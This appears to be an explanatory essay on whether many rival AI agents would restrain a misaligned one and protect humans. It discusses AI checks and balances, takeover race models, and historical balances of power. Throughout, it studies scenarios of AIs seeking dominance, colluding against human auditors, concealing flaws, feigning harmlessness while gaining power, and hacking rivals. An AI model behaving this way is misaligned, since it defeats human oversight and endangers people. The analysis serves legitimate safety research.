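# Whether many AI agents would keep a misaligned one in check, and whether that would protect humans

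## The claim and the three premises it rests on

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own to pursue a goal, for instance by writing and running code, spending money or sending messages. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and the people it affects would reject. Much AI safety research is about how to keep a misaligned AI from growing powerful enough to overrule everybody else. Some writers think it would help to have many AI agents with different owners, norms and interests. An agent that tried to take over would then have to get past all the others, much as a state bent on conquest has to get past its neighbours. If these writers are right, people could tolerate some misaligned AIs as long as the rest held them back.

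Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this view in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Five of the six authors work at Google DeepMind, and they state in a disclaimer that they speak for themselves and not for the company. They start from what they call the specification gap. People's goals are complicated and depend on context, while the objective, reward signal or rule that engineers can write into an AI is much simpler. So they expect some misalignment to survive even a best effort at removing it, and they take this as given. They also expect AIs to seek power, because they expect this in any system with many different agents, human or artificial. They worry that one entity, or one "tightly-coupled coalition", might gain overwhelming power over everyone else.

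Leibo and colleagues think it may be impossible to remove the drive for power from every AI and every human, so they would put more of the effort into institutions. They favour polycentric governance, in which several overlapping centres of authority make and enforce rules and no single one is on top, along with monitoring and sanctions. The model comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities govern shared resources. They would not give up on aligning individual AIs, but they object to relying on that alone.

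The proposal rests on a theory of how people live together. According to Leibo and colleagues, many alignment researchers assume that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability would agree on one correct set of values. Leibo and colleagues instead treat disagreement as permanent, and argue that conventions, norms and institutions hold societies together despite it. Members of opposing parties in a legislature can pass laws without sharing values, provided they follow the rules of the chamber. People obey a ruling they dislike because they accept the procedure as legitimate, because the state enforces the ruling, because they benefit from the system as a whole, or out of habit. The quilt in the title is the philosopher Richard Rorty's image for moral progress, in which people sew different patches together rather than discovering a pattern that already existed. If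 humans with incompatible values can share a society on these terms, perhaps humans and AIs can too.

The theory gives limited support for that last step. Most of the paper is about everyday conduct, such as why an assistant for comedy writers may offer a joke that a technical support assistant should not. The argument about AIs gaining overwhelming power takes up one paragraph. The reasons people obey rules also apply only partly to AIs. Enforcement and profit work on an agent that others can punish or pay, but habit and respect for procedure are part of human psychology, and a misaligned AI may or may not share them.

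Readers of the forum version questioned this point. One commenter considered an AI so powerful that nobody could sanction it. The commenter reasoned that such an AI would follow human norms only if something in its own makeup led it to, and that building this in is not very different from giving it a bare minimum of human values, which brings back the alignment problem. Another reader expected autonomous AI of superhuman speed and intelligence before 2028 and thought the discussion of well-mannered chatbots was irrelevant. A co-author replied that awkward chatbots are only the present form of the problem, and that the possible harm grows as people give AIs more authority.

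The post addresses the objection that feedback may fail to correct AIs once they can manipulate or ignore it. It proposes that people design decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger under attempts at manipulation. This is a requirement for a solution, and the post names no mechanism that meets it.

### Power-seeking, and what counts as a pole

Power-seeking is the pursuit of resources, influence and the ability to survive. The reason to expect it from AIs is that these things help with almost any goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) uses the standard term, convergent instrumental goal, for a means so widely useful that agents with very different ends would all adopt it. An AI need not be conscious to seek power, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, since developers train AI systems towards complex strategic behaviour whether or not anything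 in them consciously strategises. The same work cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought the evidence too weak to justify great confidence either that power-seeking by misaligned AIs gravely threatens humanity's survival or that it poses no threat at all. The 2026 work also argues that those who do not put power first tend to lose influence to those who do, which matters more when there are many agents than when there is one. A population of mostly unambitious AIs could therefore end up under the control of the few ambitious ones, unless something stops them.

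In a unipolar world, one AI or one coalition can dictate to all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton, which he defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). In a multipolar world, several AIs, or coalitions of AIs and people, hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. These are the ends of a range. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* places one superintelligent system under a global authority that keeps order by surveillance at the unipolar end, and a varied network of AI agents and human actors at the other. A bid for dominance is an attempt by one AI or coalition to gain lasting power over all others, so cornering a market for a few years does not count.

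There can be far fewer poles than agents. A thousand copies of one model form a single pole if they all take instructions from one coordinator, however many separate tasks they perform. A government and the AIs it controls may also form a single pole.

### Three ways for AIs to check AIs

Writers describe arrangements that have little in common as checks and balances, so evidence for one can look like evidence for another.

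One hope that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, describes in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* is "AI checks and balances" within a single company. The developer has some of its AIs criticise the plans of others, examine their inner workings for unintended aims, and audit their behaviour at random. The method depends on giving the auditor a different incentive from the AI it audits. The audited AI looks for answers that humans will rate highly, while the auditor is rewarded for showing that a highly rated answer is misleading.

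His example is software security. An AI with a hidden aim might notice a flaw in a program and keep quiet, in case the flaw becomes useful later. Suppose the developer instead trains several AIs purely to find and patch flaws, and each scores well only by finding something the others missed. An AI that keeps quiet about a flaw then loses the reward for reporting it. It also has less to gain from keeping quiet, because another AI may report the same flaw anyway.

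Karnofsky sees two ways that using AIs to audit other AIs could go wrong. The AIs might coordinate against the humans, for instance if an auditor can best achieve its unintended aims by not reporting the most important problems it finds. Using AIs that differ greatly from one another would make coordination harder. The argument between the auditor and the audited AI might also become too difficult for humans to judge. He compares the human to an eight-year-old who has asked one adult to check whether another is lying and must then decide which to believe. He thinks it is "genuinely uncertain" whether the child could work out the truth.

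Under rivalry, AIs with different owners or goals obstruct one another because each stands to lose if another wins, so no developer needs to be in charge. *Resilience via fragmented power*, a forum post, observes that a misaligned AI becomes a problem only when it can exercise substantial power, and looks for something like a police force or an immune system to stop the misaligned AIs that people will inevitably build. One option it considers is a policing AI that tolerates others as long as they do not accumulate too much power. But an AI strong enough to restrain all the others would already hold the dominant position that the arrangement was meant to prevent.

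David Dalrymple, who until recently directed a British government-funded AI safety programme, hopes instead for a coalition of aligned AIs. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he expects rogue AIs to appear but to be outnumbered by aligned ones. He wants mathematical proof tools that would let the aligned AIs verify claims to one another and defend together. He pictures a council of five to thirty-one centres of power, built on different model weights and cultures, in which no single defector would matter. His estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe has fallen from over 70% in 2022 to under 5%. Leibo and colleagues want an order that can tolerate misaligned members, whereas Dalrymple's coalition works because "every good AI is good in the same way", so it first needs alignment to succeed in most cases.

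A legal or institutional order among AIs adds rules and enforcement to rivalry. The most detailed plan comes from Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper that shares two authors with the quilt paper. They think general intelligence may first appear in a network of narrower agents that pass work to one another. They would keep these agents in a controlled market, walled off from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, and have humans verify outputs before they affect the outside world. The market rules are one layer of protection, and the others are safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. No layer has to be perfect, provided the layers do not all fail for the same reasons. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the agents may collude against the interests of the humans who are supposed to check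 them or whom they are supposed to serve. They also note that agents built as copies of one model can communicate at very high bandwidth, which helps them collude as much as it helps them do legitimate work together.

Whether a world of many AIs would be safe for humans depends mainly on rivalry and law among the AIs. Karnofsky's audits could make each developer's systems more trustworthy, which would help in any world, but a developer cannot audit someone else's AIs.

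### The three premises

To get from "there will be many AIs" to "humans will be safe from a misaligned one", the argument needs three things to be true:

1. Persistence: several AIs of comparable power exist, and this lasts.
2. Resistance: enough of them oppose any bid for dominance.
3. Protection: what they preserve by opposing it includes human lives and interests.

If any of these premises is false, the argument fails, though people might still be safe for another reason, such as a dominant AI that happens to treat them well. All three premises are also less likely to hold together than any one of them is alone. Suppose, for illustration, that persistence has an 80% chance of holding, resistance has an 80% chance if persistence holds, and protection has an 80% chance if both do. The chance that all three hold is then about 51%.

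Persistence matters even if the AIs have good goals and are willing to act on them. Suppose three companies run three AIs of about equal strength, and all three AIs would fight a bid for dominance and protect people. Then one of them finds a way to speed up its own improvement, and within months it is far ahead. When it makes its bid, the other two oppose it with everything they have, but they lose because they are no longer comparable in strength.

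Resistance can fail even when the AIs are evenly matched. For example, one of ten equal AIs might propose to set aside the rules that protect human life and property, and offer a share of the proceeds to any that join. If six accept, the three that refuse are too few to stop the seven. For the premise to hold, enough of the others must engage in counterbalancing, which means joining forces or arming against whoever is making the bid for power. An AI that stays out of the fight avoids this burden and still benefits if the others win. Leibo and colleagues describe the same free-rider problem among the human parties to a safety agreement, and it applies equally to AIs. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) notes that a single aggressor can do a great deal of damage even when most parties prefer peace, because it can set off an arms race or a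 confrontation that draws in the others.

The protection premise is the easiest to overlook, because it can fail even if every check works. For example, five AIs could be so evenly matched that whenever one tried to take more, the other four pushed it back. They could agree on a treaty that divided land, energy and computing hardware among themselves. Because none of them would need human labour or consent, the treaty would have no clause about humans, and solar farms would spread over the fields that grow people's food. No AI would ever dominate, but humans would have lost their leverage, meaning what others would lose if a party withheld its work, consent or resources, or fought back. Dalrymple lists competition between solar farms and farmland among the ways his forecast could turn out wrong.

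Writers on AI risk disagree about how far a multipolar world would protect people. *The polarity problem draft* suggests that multipolar outcomes are likely to be safer for humanity because humans are less likely to lose their power in them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith argues that what matters is whether humans have been left out, by one AI or by many that compete and cooperate with each other, rather than the number of poles. Chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human or institution rules the world. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in his response to Dalrymple's estimate in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. He argues that even with a 95% chance that alignment works, 5% would be only the minimum chance of catastrophe, since superintelligences that do exactly what their owners mean could still compete for resources until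 humans can no longer keep up.

Leibo and colleagues say little about this premise. Their stated aim is to keep any patch from growing dominant enough to threaten the stability of the whole quilt, but a quilt could be stable without any human patches. In their longer 2024 paper, they wrote that historical precedent makes AI-only social structures unlikely, at least on Earth, because human politics and institutions are so entrenched here. When a commenter on the forum post challenged that sentence, a co-author conceded that it does not really follow from the theory.

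## What balances among states and firms have and have not protected

The best-known argument that rivals hold one another back is balance-of-power theory, which is about states. Scholars use the phrase loosely, and in 1953 the political scientist Ernst Haas counted eight meanings of it. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) uses a version from a later review by Jack Levy. In this version, no state comes to dominate a system of several states, because the leading states see the threat and act to stop it.

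Realists, who explain politics among states mainly by power and security, disagree about why this should happen. Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* was a standard textbook of the Cold War, thought that statesmen always strive for more power and that a balance results when their ambitions collide. Kenneth Waltz saw power as a means to security. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, an essay from the late 1980s, he argues that too little power invites attack, while too much frightens other states into arming and joining forces. His earlier *Theory of International Politics* (1979) concludes that states prefer to join the weaker of two coalitions, because a state that helps the stronger side win must then live with a winner it cannot restrain.

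Balancing does not depend on good or shared values. One of Waltz's examples is the 1894 alliance between republican France and tsarist Russia, which had little in common except fear of Germany. This independence from values is much of the theory's appeal to people who expect some AIs to be misaligned.

States can counterbalance a leading power partly by copying its weapons and institutions. They may instead side with it to be spared or to share in the spoils, which political scientists call bandwagoning. According to Kaufman and colleagues, if balance-of-power theory is right, strong states should resist a rising power because they can make a difference, and its close neighbours should resist because they have the most to fear. Distant states will be tempted to leave the resistance to others, and only very weak and exposed states should give in.

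Stephen Walt, another realist, argued that states respond to threat, which depends on another state's power, how near it is, how well its forces are suited to attack, and how hostile it seems. If Walt is right, the strongest state may meet little opposition as long as it appears harmless. A misaligned AI would then have a reason to appear harmless while it gained power.

### Whom the theory expects to survive

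The theory's proponents expect the great powers to keep their independence, but they generally do not promise peace. Kaufman and colleagues treat whether balances bring peace or war as a separate question, and some of the evidence on it is discouraging. *Dangerous balances, 1816–1989* (2002), a study of wars between great powers, found the danger among neighbours of roughly equal strength. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* looked at the rare clear cases of systems with three great powers and found them more prone to devastating wars than systems with two or with many. Preserving a balance can also require enormous wars, like those the coalitions fought to stop Napoleon and Hitler.

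Balances of power do not guarantee protection for small states either. The textbook writers Jackson and Sørensen explain in *Realism* that realists consider weaker powers to be of secondary importance. Great powers have often used small states to settle disputes with one another. Morgenthau called this practice compensation. SuperSummary's study guide to *Politics Among Nations* describes it as a common way of preserving a balance in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, in which two or more powers avoided hostilities by dividing territory between them.

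In a hypothetical example, two rivals each have a strength of 10, and a small country between them has resources worth 4. If one rival takes the whole country, it leads by 14 to 10, and the other has good reason to fight. If they take half each, both have 12, so the balance between them stays even although the small country no longer exists.

A weak party can also suffer without anyone annexing it. Prospect's *The 500 year war*, a review of a history of Europe since the fifteenth century, describes the weak and divided German lands as the arena where the powers fought over who would dominate the continent. In the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, those lands lost perhaps a fifth or more of their people. The balance still counts as a success, because no power came to dominate Europe.

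### How well the theory has done

Almost everything scholars believed about the balance of power came from modern Europe and the twentieth century, and Kaufman and colleagues wanted to know whether it held elsewhere. They collected eight case studies, which include the Assyrian empire (900 to 600 BCE), the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after the Spanish conquest, and East Asia up to 1900 CE. For each system they asked whether several powers remained standing and whether states tried to stop the strongest. Asking both gave the theory its best chance, since states might have resisted and lost for unrelated reasons.

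The usual outcome was hegemony. The book's last chapter has a larger dataset that covers most of known international history. According to a blogger's summary, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), balancing worked as expected only about half the time.

Half is still much more than never. The test also used a lower bar for domination than the one that matters for AI, which is lasting power over everyone. Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, and they classify a system as hierarchical once one state dominates most of it. Rome meets this definition even though Parthia and the German tribes stayed outside its control.

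The reasons given for why balancing fails among states carry over to AIs better than the figures for how often it fails. One is the free-rider problem, since each state would rather leave the fighting to others. States are also often unsure who the real threat is. If several are ambitious, opposing one may clear the way for another, and a state may reasonably help a strong but distant power against a weaker one next door. The rising power can also make separate offers to its opponents, or bribe officials inside them.

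China in the third century BCE shows how these work together. The state of Qin faced six rivals that could in principle have combined against it. Qin's diplomats worked to split their alliances, and its armies then conquered the six one at a time between 230 and 221 BCE. Qi, the furthest from Qin, stood aside while the other five fell, then surrendered with hardly a fight.

Kaufman and colleagues also stress how well a conqueror can use what it conquers. An empire that governs new provinces badly gains little from them and may exhaust itself putting down revolts, but one that governs them well grows stronger with each conquest, and the balance can collapse quickly. An AI that seized a data centre could perhaps put the chips to work for itself within hours, with no population to pacify, so a balance among such AIs might be fragile. Kaufman and colleagues also note that newcomers can rescue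 a balance. Russia and the United States entered the European contest from its edges and tipped it against the states trying to dominate the centre.

Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory in 2009. In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, he concludes that the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory, though a weak one might be defensible. In the weak version, states may often resist a rising power, but the rising power may win anyway. This version gives up the link between what states do and how the system turns out, which was the part of the theory that was valuable for the question of AI.

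Europe remains the theory's best case, but the pattern is weaker at sea. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) compared alliances over the last five centuries in the European system with those in the global maritime system. Coalitions against the leading power were frequent in Europe and much rarer at sea. As power became more concentrated in the maritime system, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

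A leading AI might rely more on trade, like Britain in 1850, than on conquest, like Napoleon. If it sold useful services and took nothing from the other AIs, they would have reason to join it. Joining might do no harm while the leader's aims stayed commercial, but by the time those aims changed, the others could depend on it too heavily to resist.

### States that disappeared

Small states between rivals have fared worse than small states in general. In *State Death in the International System*, Tanisha Fazal (2004) studied the deaths of states using event history analysis, a statistical method that estimates how different conditions change the chance of an event over time. After controlling for power, alliances and the changes that followed the Second World War, she found that buffer states, those caught between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states.

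Her explanation is that both rivals might prefer to leave the buffer alone, but neither can credibly promise to. Each fears that the other will seize it and gain strength and a better position, so each has a reason to seize it first. In this case the rivalry endangers the weak state, and a stronger rivalry would endanger it more.

Fazal also found that a state's power had only a tenuous relationship to its survival, and that violent state death almost stopped after 1945. According to her later book *State Death*, half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but states now rarely disappear. She credits changing norms about conquest for the decline. Among other changes at about the same time, nuclear weapons arrived and the United States became militarily dominant, so it is hard to say how much the norms did by themselves. Outsiders have sometimes enforced them. After Iraq annexed Kuwait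 in 1990, a US-led coalition drove Iraq out within seven months, although Kuwait's oil gave the coalition another reason to act.

This is more encouraging for the weak than anything in balance-of-power theory. But it comes from a world where powerful states supported a rule against conquest, and many had their own reasons to want it.

### Poland, the Haudenosaunee and Belgium

Poland in the eighteenth century was large and poorly defended, with Russia, Prussia and Austria on its borders. Around 1770 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was alarmed enough by the prospect of Russian gains on the Danube to consider fighting. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which Russia would moderate its demands on the Ottomans and take part of Poland instead. Prussia and Austria would take Polish territory too, so that none of the three gained an advantage over the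 others. In 1772 they took nearly a third of Poland's territory.

The Poles then followed the theory by allying with Prussia in 1790 and adopting a constitution in 1791 that would have strengthened the state. Russia invaded the next year. Prussia abandoned its ally and in 1793 joined Russia in a second partition. After an uprising failed, all three powers divided what was left in 1795, and no independent Polish state existed again until 1918.

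James Sofka, who studied the diplomacy of the period, argues that the major states wanted primacy and that any balance that emerged was probably unintended. Poland's fate would be the same whether or not they were aiming for balance. The rivals watched one another closely throughout, which only made them more careful to take equal shares.

The people of Poland outlived their state. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy, which a population can survive. The three monarchies that partitioned Poland wanted peasants, taxes and recruits, so they had reasons to keep its inhabitants alive. AIs that divided the Earth among themselves might have no such reasons to keep humans alive.

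The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, did better for a long time. They were a confederacy of five nations, later six, in what is now New York State, between the French in Canada and the British colonies on the coast. In 1701 they made peace with the French at Montreal and renewed their ties with the English at Albany. They kept a good deal of freedom for about half a century afterwards. Both empires feared having them as enemies and courted them with gifts, trade and weapons. If one empire treated them badly, they could lean towards the other.

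This worked only while two empires were competing. In 1759 Haudenosaunee warriors helped the British take Fort Niagara from the French. French Canada surrendered in 1760, and France gave up its claim in the 1763 peace. By then the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, had cut back gifts and ammunition because he saw no reason to keep paying for friendship. Many of the Seneca, a Haudenosaunee nation, joined a wider Native uprising that year, and the British returned to diplomacy and drew a line to limit settlement. The Haudenosaunee could still gain something by fighting, but less than when both empires wanted their support.

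The American Revolution again gave the Haudenosaunee rivals to choose between, and the choice split their confederacy. Most of those who fought sided with Britain, while many Oneida and Tuscarora sided with the Americans. An American army burned dozens of Haudenosaunee towns in 1779. Britain gave up its claims south of the Great Lakes to the United States in the 1783 peace treaty, which did not mention Britain's Native allies.

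When Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, its position looked much like Poland's, because it was small and had France on one side and Prussia on another. Charles de Flahaut, a French diplomat, drew up a plan to partition it, but the plan failed. In 1839 five great powers, Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia, signed a treaty that recognised Belgium as an independent and permanently neutral state.

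The main difference was that Britain wanted no great power to hold the coast facing the Thames and did not want to hold it itself. A slice of Belgium would have been poor compensation for a French naval base at Antwerp, so a bargain like the one that satisfied Austria in 1772 would not have satisfied Britain. Britain was also strong enough to be taken seriously. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain made a treaty with each of them, promising to help defend Belgium against whichever one invaded, and neither did.

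Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, and Britain went to war. German troops killed more than 5,000 Belgian civilians in the opening months and occupied nearly the whole country for four years, until Belgium recovered its independence in 1918. Few guarantees to a small state have worked better, but this one did not prevent the killings or the occupation.

Switzerland avoided even that. The powers recognised its neutrality in 1815, and its neighbours preferred the Alpine passes to be in neutral hands rather than a rival's. The Swiss also had an army and mountains that would have made an invasion difficult. Switzerland is probably the kind of exception that Fazal allows for. According to the publisher's description of her book, buffer states tend to die except in rare cases where something constrains their neighbours' resources or incentives. Efremova (2019) argues in *Small States in Great Power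 Politics* that in certain circumstances small states also influence great powers in ways that soften the rivalry between them.

### Firms and their customers

Markets are a more encouraging example of rivalry. Two bakeries on one street have no treaty to protect their customers and may not care about them. If one raises its prices or sells stale bread, people go to the other. The customers are individually weak, but competition protects them because each has money that both bakeries want and can spend it at either. The Haudenosaunee were in a similar position before 1760, while Britain and France were competing for their support.

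Competition among firms stops protecting buyers if the firms agree on a price. In the early 1990s the American company Archer Daniels Midland and several Asian producers secretly fixed the price of lysine, an additive for animal feed, and raised it by about 70% within a year. The American government, rather than the farmers who paid the higher price, broke up the cartel. It prosecuted after an Archer Daniels Midland executive became an FBI informant and recorded the meetings. Competition protected the buyers again only because an authority stronger than the firms enforced a law against collusion. AIs that agreed to divide up a market, or the planet, might have no such authority above them.

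Even fierce competition does not protect people who have nothing to spend. Eflornithine treats sleeping sickness, a disease that kills mostly poor people in rural Africa. Its manufacturer stopped making it for them in the 1990s because there was no profit in it. In 2000 the same compound went on sale in the United States in a cream that slows the growth of facial hair. Production for patients with sleeping sickness resumed after a campaign by doctors and the World Health Organization, when the manufacturer agreed in 2001 to donate the drug. Competition among drug companies had not helped these patients, who depended on other people's goodwill.

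Competition can also make things worse for people outside the exchange. A factory that pays to clean its waste water has higher costs than a rival that pours it into the river, and may lose customers as a result. If every factory pollutes, the people downstream suffer no matter how many factories there are. AIs competing for energy and land could harm humans in the same way, even if none of them wished to.

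### When a balance protects a weak third party

A few historical cases cannot establish a law, and humans among AIs would differ from Belgians among Europeans in important ways. Still, the weak parties that came through had either a protector with its own reasons to keep them safe or something to bargain with. For humans relying on a protector, the conditions are these:

1. **Some powerful AI or coalition would lose something it values if humans went under.** This could be because it cares about people or because it needs something only they can provide. It is not enough for it to oppose the AI that is making a bid for dominance, since Prussia opposed Russian expansion and still took its share of Poland.
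2. **The others cannot buy it off with a share of what humans have.** Land, energy and chips are easy to divide. An AI that protected people only to keep these out of a rival's hands might accept half of them instead, whereas an AI that cared about the people themselves would have no reason to take that deal.
3. **It can see an attack coming and stop it before the damage is permanent.** Belgium could regain its independence after four years of occupation. Humans could not recover from extinction, and might not recover from losing control of every farm, weapon and power station.

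Humans without a protector would need leverage, and the conditions for that are different:

1. **Humans have something that the AIs want and can get only with human cooperation.** Whether they would keep anything of the kind as AIs improve is a question about technology and economics as much as politics.
2. **At least two AIs want it, and they do not agree to stop bidding.** Losing one of the bidders cost the Haudenosaunee much of their bargaining power, and a cartel among the remaining AIs would do the same to humans.
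3. **Humans can withhold it together.** If an AI can get what it needs from one government or company, the refusal of all the others gives them little to bargain with.

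## Whether several AIs of comparable power would last

Whether several AIs of comparable power would last depends partly on timing. Even if they started out almost equal, the first to become dangerous could disable the others before they were ready. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled this race in their draft paper "The Polarity Problem", which suggests that multipolar outcomes are probably safer for humanity. The draft seems never to have been published in a journal, and the Center for AI Safety's *Simon Goldstein* page lists it without one.

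### The lag–attack–defence model

The simplest version has two AIs, both of which plan strategically and seek power. The leader comes into existence first and the follower some time later. Four lengths of time matter:

- Takeoff time runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it pursues its goals autonomously and has the ability to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. It is the same for both AIs.
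- Lag time is how much later the follower begins its takeoff.
- Attack time is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and put in place a defence.

An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has not finished its defence, and fails against one that has. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the follower defends as soon as it can. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader therefore wins outright if

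takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time.

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

attack time < lag time + defence time.

Suppose takeoff takes 20 days, the follower starts 15 days late, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3. The leader's attack comes on day 50. The follower finishes its defence 12 days earlier, on day 38, so both AIs survive. If takeoff took 200 days instead, the attack would come on day 230 and the defence would be ready on day 218, still 12 days earlier.

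A leader that attacks has an advantage, because the follower has to make up its lag as well as build a defence. If the attack takes 10 days and the follower is 7 days behind, the follower must build its defence in under 3 days. If attack and defence take equally long, the leader wins however small the lag.

Nick Bostrom argued earlier that the shape of the takeoff matters too. In his example, a project needs nine months to get from human level to a crossover point, where progress speeds up, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then reaches superintelligence in month 12, while its rival does not reach the crossover point until month 15. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein get a different answer because a finished defence in their model works against any attacker, however capable. They acknowledge that the shape of the takeoff matters again once the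 chance of winning depends on how strong each side is. Bostrom's version seems more realistic, since a defence that would stop an equal might not stop a far more capable AI.

### How the chances move

Nobody knows the three remaining times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give them normal (bell-shaped) distributions. In their example of a safe race, the lag averages 15, attack time 30 and defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. Lag plus defence minus attack then averages −12. If the three times are independent, their variances add up to 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.4. The leader wins only if the result is above zero, which is about 2.75 standard deviations above the average and has a probability of about 0.003.

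In the paper's other example, the lag averages 60, attack time 6 and defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. The lag plus defence time minus attack time now averages +57, with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so the leader is almost certain to win.

These results are very sensitive to the inputs. If the lag alone grows from 15 to 30 in the first example, the leader's chance rises from 0.003 to about 0.75. The results also depend heavily on the narrow spreads. With the original averages but standard deviations of 10 for the lag and attack time, which still seems narrow for a technology that does not exist yet, the leader's chance is about 0.2.

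A cruder method only ranks the lag, the attack time and the defence time by length. The leader is sure to win if the lag is longer than the attack time, or if defence takes longer than attack. Someone who expects the lag to last months, and attacks and defences to take days, might see a 92% chance that at least one of these conditions holds, which would make the chance of a unipolar outcome at least 92%.

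Holding back computing power could help preserve a multipolar world, because slowing both attack and defence can give a follower time to protect itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a case in which attack takes 100 units of time, defence takes 50, and the follower is 51 behind the leader. The follower's defence is ready at 101, so the leader just wins. If scarce resources make attack and defence both take 50% longer while the lag stays at 51, the attack is ready at 150 and the defence at 126, so the follower survives.

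Faster AIs have to take off closer together for several of them to last. Suppose both AIs in the safe race, where the lag is 15 days, work twice as fast once they have taken off. Attack time falls to 15 days and defence time to 1.5 days, but the follower still starts 15 days late, so it loses.

### Whether the leader would attack

An AI that could attack might still decide against it. In a later version of the model, the leader attacks only if it expects attacking to be worth more than leaving its rival alone. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 20 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack if its chance of success is above 20%. If its rivals could retaliate so heavily that a failed attack was worth −100, it would need a chance above 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that making failure worse for the attacker may be more practical than changing attack or defence times directly.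 The follower should defend if it has any chance of finishing in time, since being caught with an unfinished defence is no worse than being caught with none.

More AIs make a complete victory harder, because the leader has to beat each rival's defence and split its resources among the attacks. If it had an independent 90% chance of beating each of five rivals, it would have a 59% chance of beating all five. An AI that does not know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend, because a rival might be ahead and strike first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest keeping AIs uncertain about one another's capabilities. They admit that this looks odd to political scientists, who often expect better information to prevent wars by making bargains easier to reach, but their model does not include bargaining.

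However, having more AI projects makes it harder for humanity to decide against building power-seeking AIs at all, or to find and disable the dangerous ones.

### What happens after the first round

The basic model ends after a single exchange, and the outcome counts as multipolar if the follower finishes its defence in time. But the persistence premise requires the balance of power to last for years or decades. Several things could end that balance without a successful attack.

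AIs of comparable power could become unequal without attacking each other if they grow at different rates. Suppose two AIs begin with equal resources, and one grows by 30% a year and the other by 20%. After ten years the faster-growing one would have about 2.2 times the other's resources, and after twenty years about five times.

Mergers could also reduce the number of poles. One company might buy another, a government might take over several developers, or two AIs might agree to pool their resources and act as one. The model cannot represent any of this. It also treats the AIs' goals as fixed, although competition could change them.

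Coalitions could keep one AI from dominating the others. A leader that can defeat any single rival might lose to three of them together. If AIs grow more slowly as they get bigger, the smaller ones have time to see the danger and combine. Coalitions of states have stopped a dominant power only some of the time, and a coalition of AIs would need to form before the leader was too strong for all of them together.

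### When a small lead becomes decisive

A lead of three months could be trivial or decisive, depending on how much an AI improves in that time. If two AIs double in capability at the same steady rate and one started earlier, the leader is 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time) times as capable as the follower. With a three-month lead, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable if capability doubles every year, 8 times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week.

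Steady doubling assumes that each gain in capability makes the AI proportionally better at producing the next one. If the returns to self-improvement are lower than that, growth slows and the follower closes the gap in relative terms, though it may never draw level. If they are higher, even a tiny lead can become enormous. Experience with training language models points to diminishing returns, since developers must multiply the computing power they use for each equal improvement in a model's predictions. This is weak evidence about self-improvement, because an AI might find better methods instead of just using more chips.

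The length of one round of improvement matters too. Training a new leading model can take several months, so a company three months ahead may not have time to finish one round before its rival catches up. An AI that could improve its own software, or learn new skills without retraining, would finish each round much faster.

AI developers already hand much of their programming and some of their research to AI systems. This speeds up development, but by less than the share of work might suggest. If AIs did half the work instantly and people still did the other half at the old pace, progress would only double in speed. The remaining human work and the wait for experiments would limit the pace. A company whose AIs removed those last bottlenecks could quickly pull ahead of its rivals, possibly without their knowledge.

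The leader would also have to turn its ability into power before the others caught up. Building factories, earning enough money to buy up the world's chips, or winning elections would probably take longer than a few months. Breaking into rivals' computers could be much faster, and an AI that did so might sabotage a competitor's training or delete the competitor. Computer security therefore matters a great deal to whether several AIs would stay comparable in power, especially when the leading developers are close in capability.

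### How far apart the developers were in late 2026

Tests of hacking ability give some idea of how close the leading models are in ability. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It was the first model to do so, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of the institute's full attack simulations. The institute's interpretation, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, is that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems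 during security evaluations over the summer.

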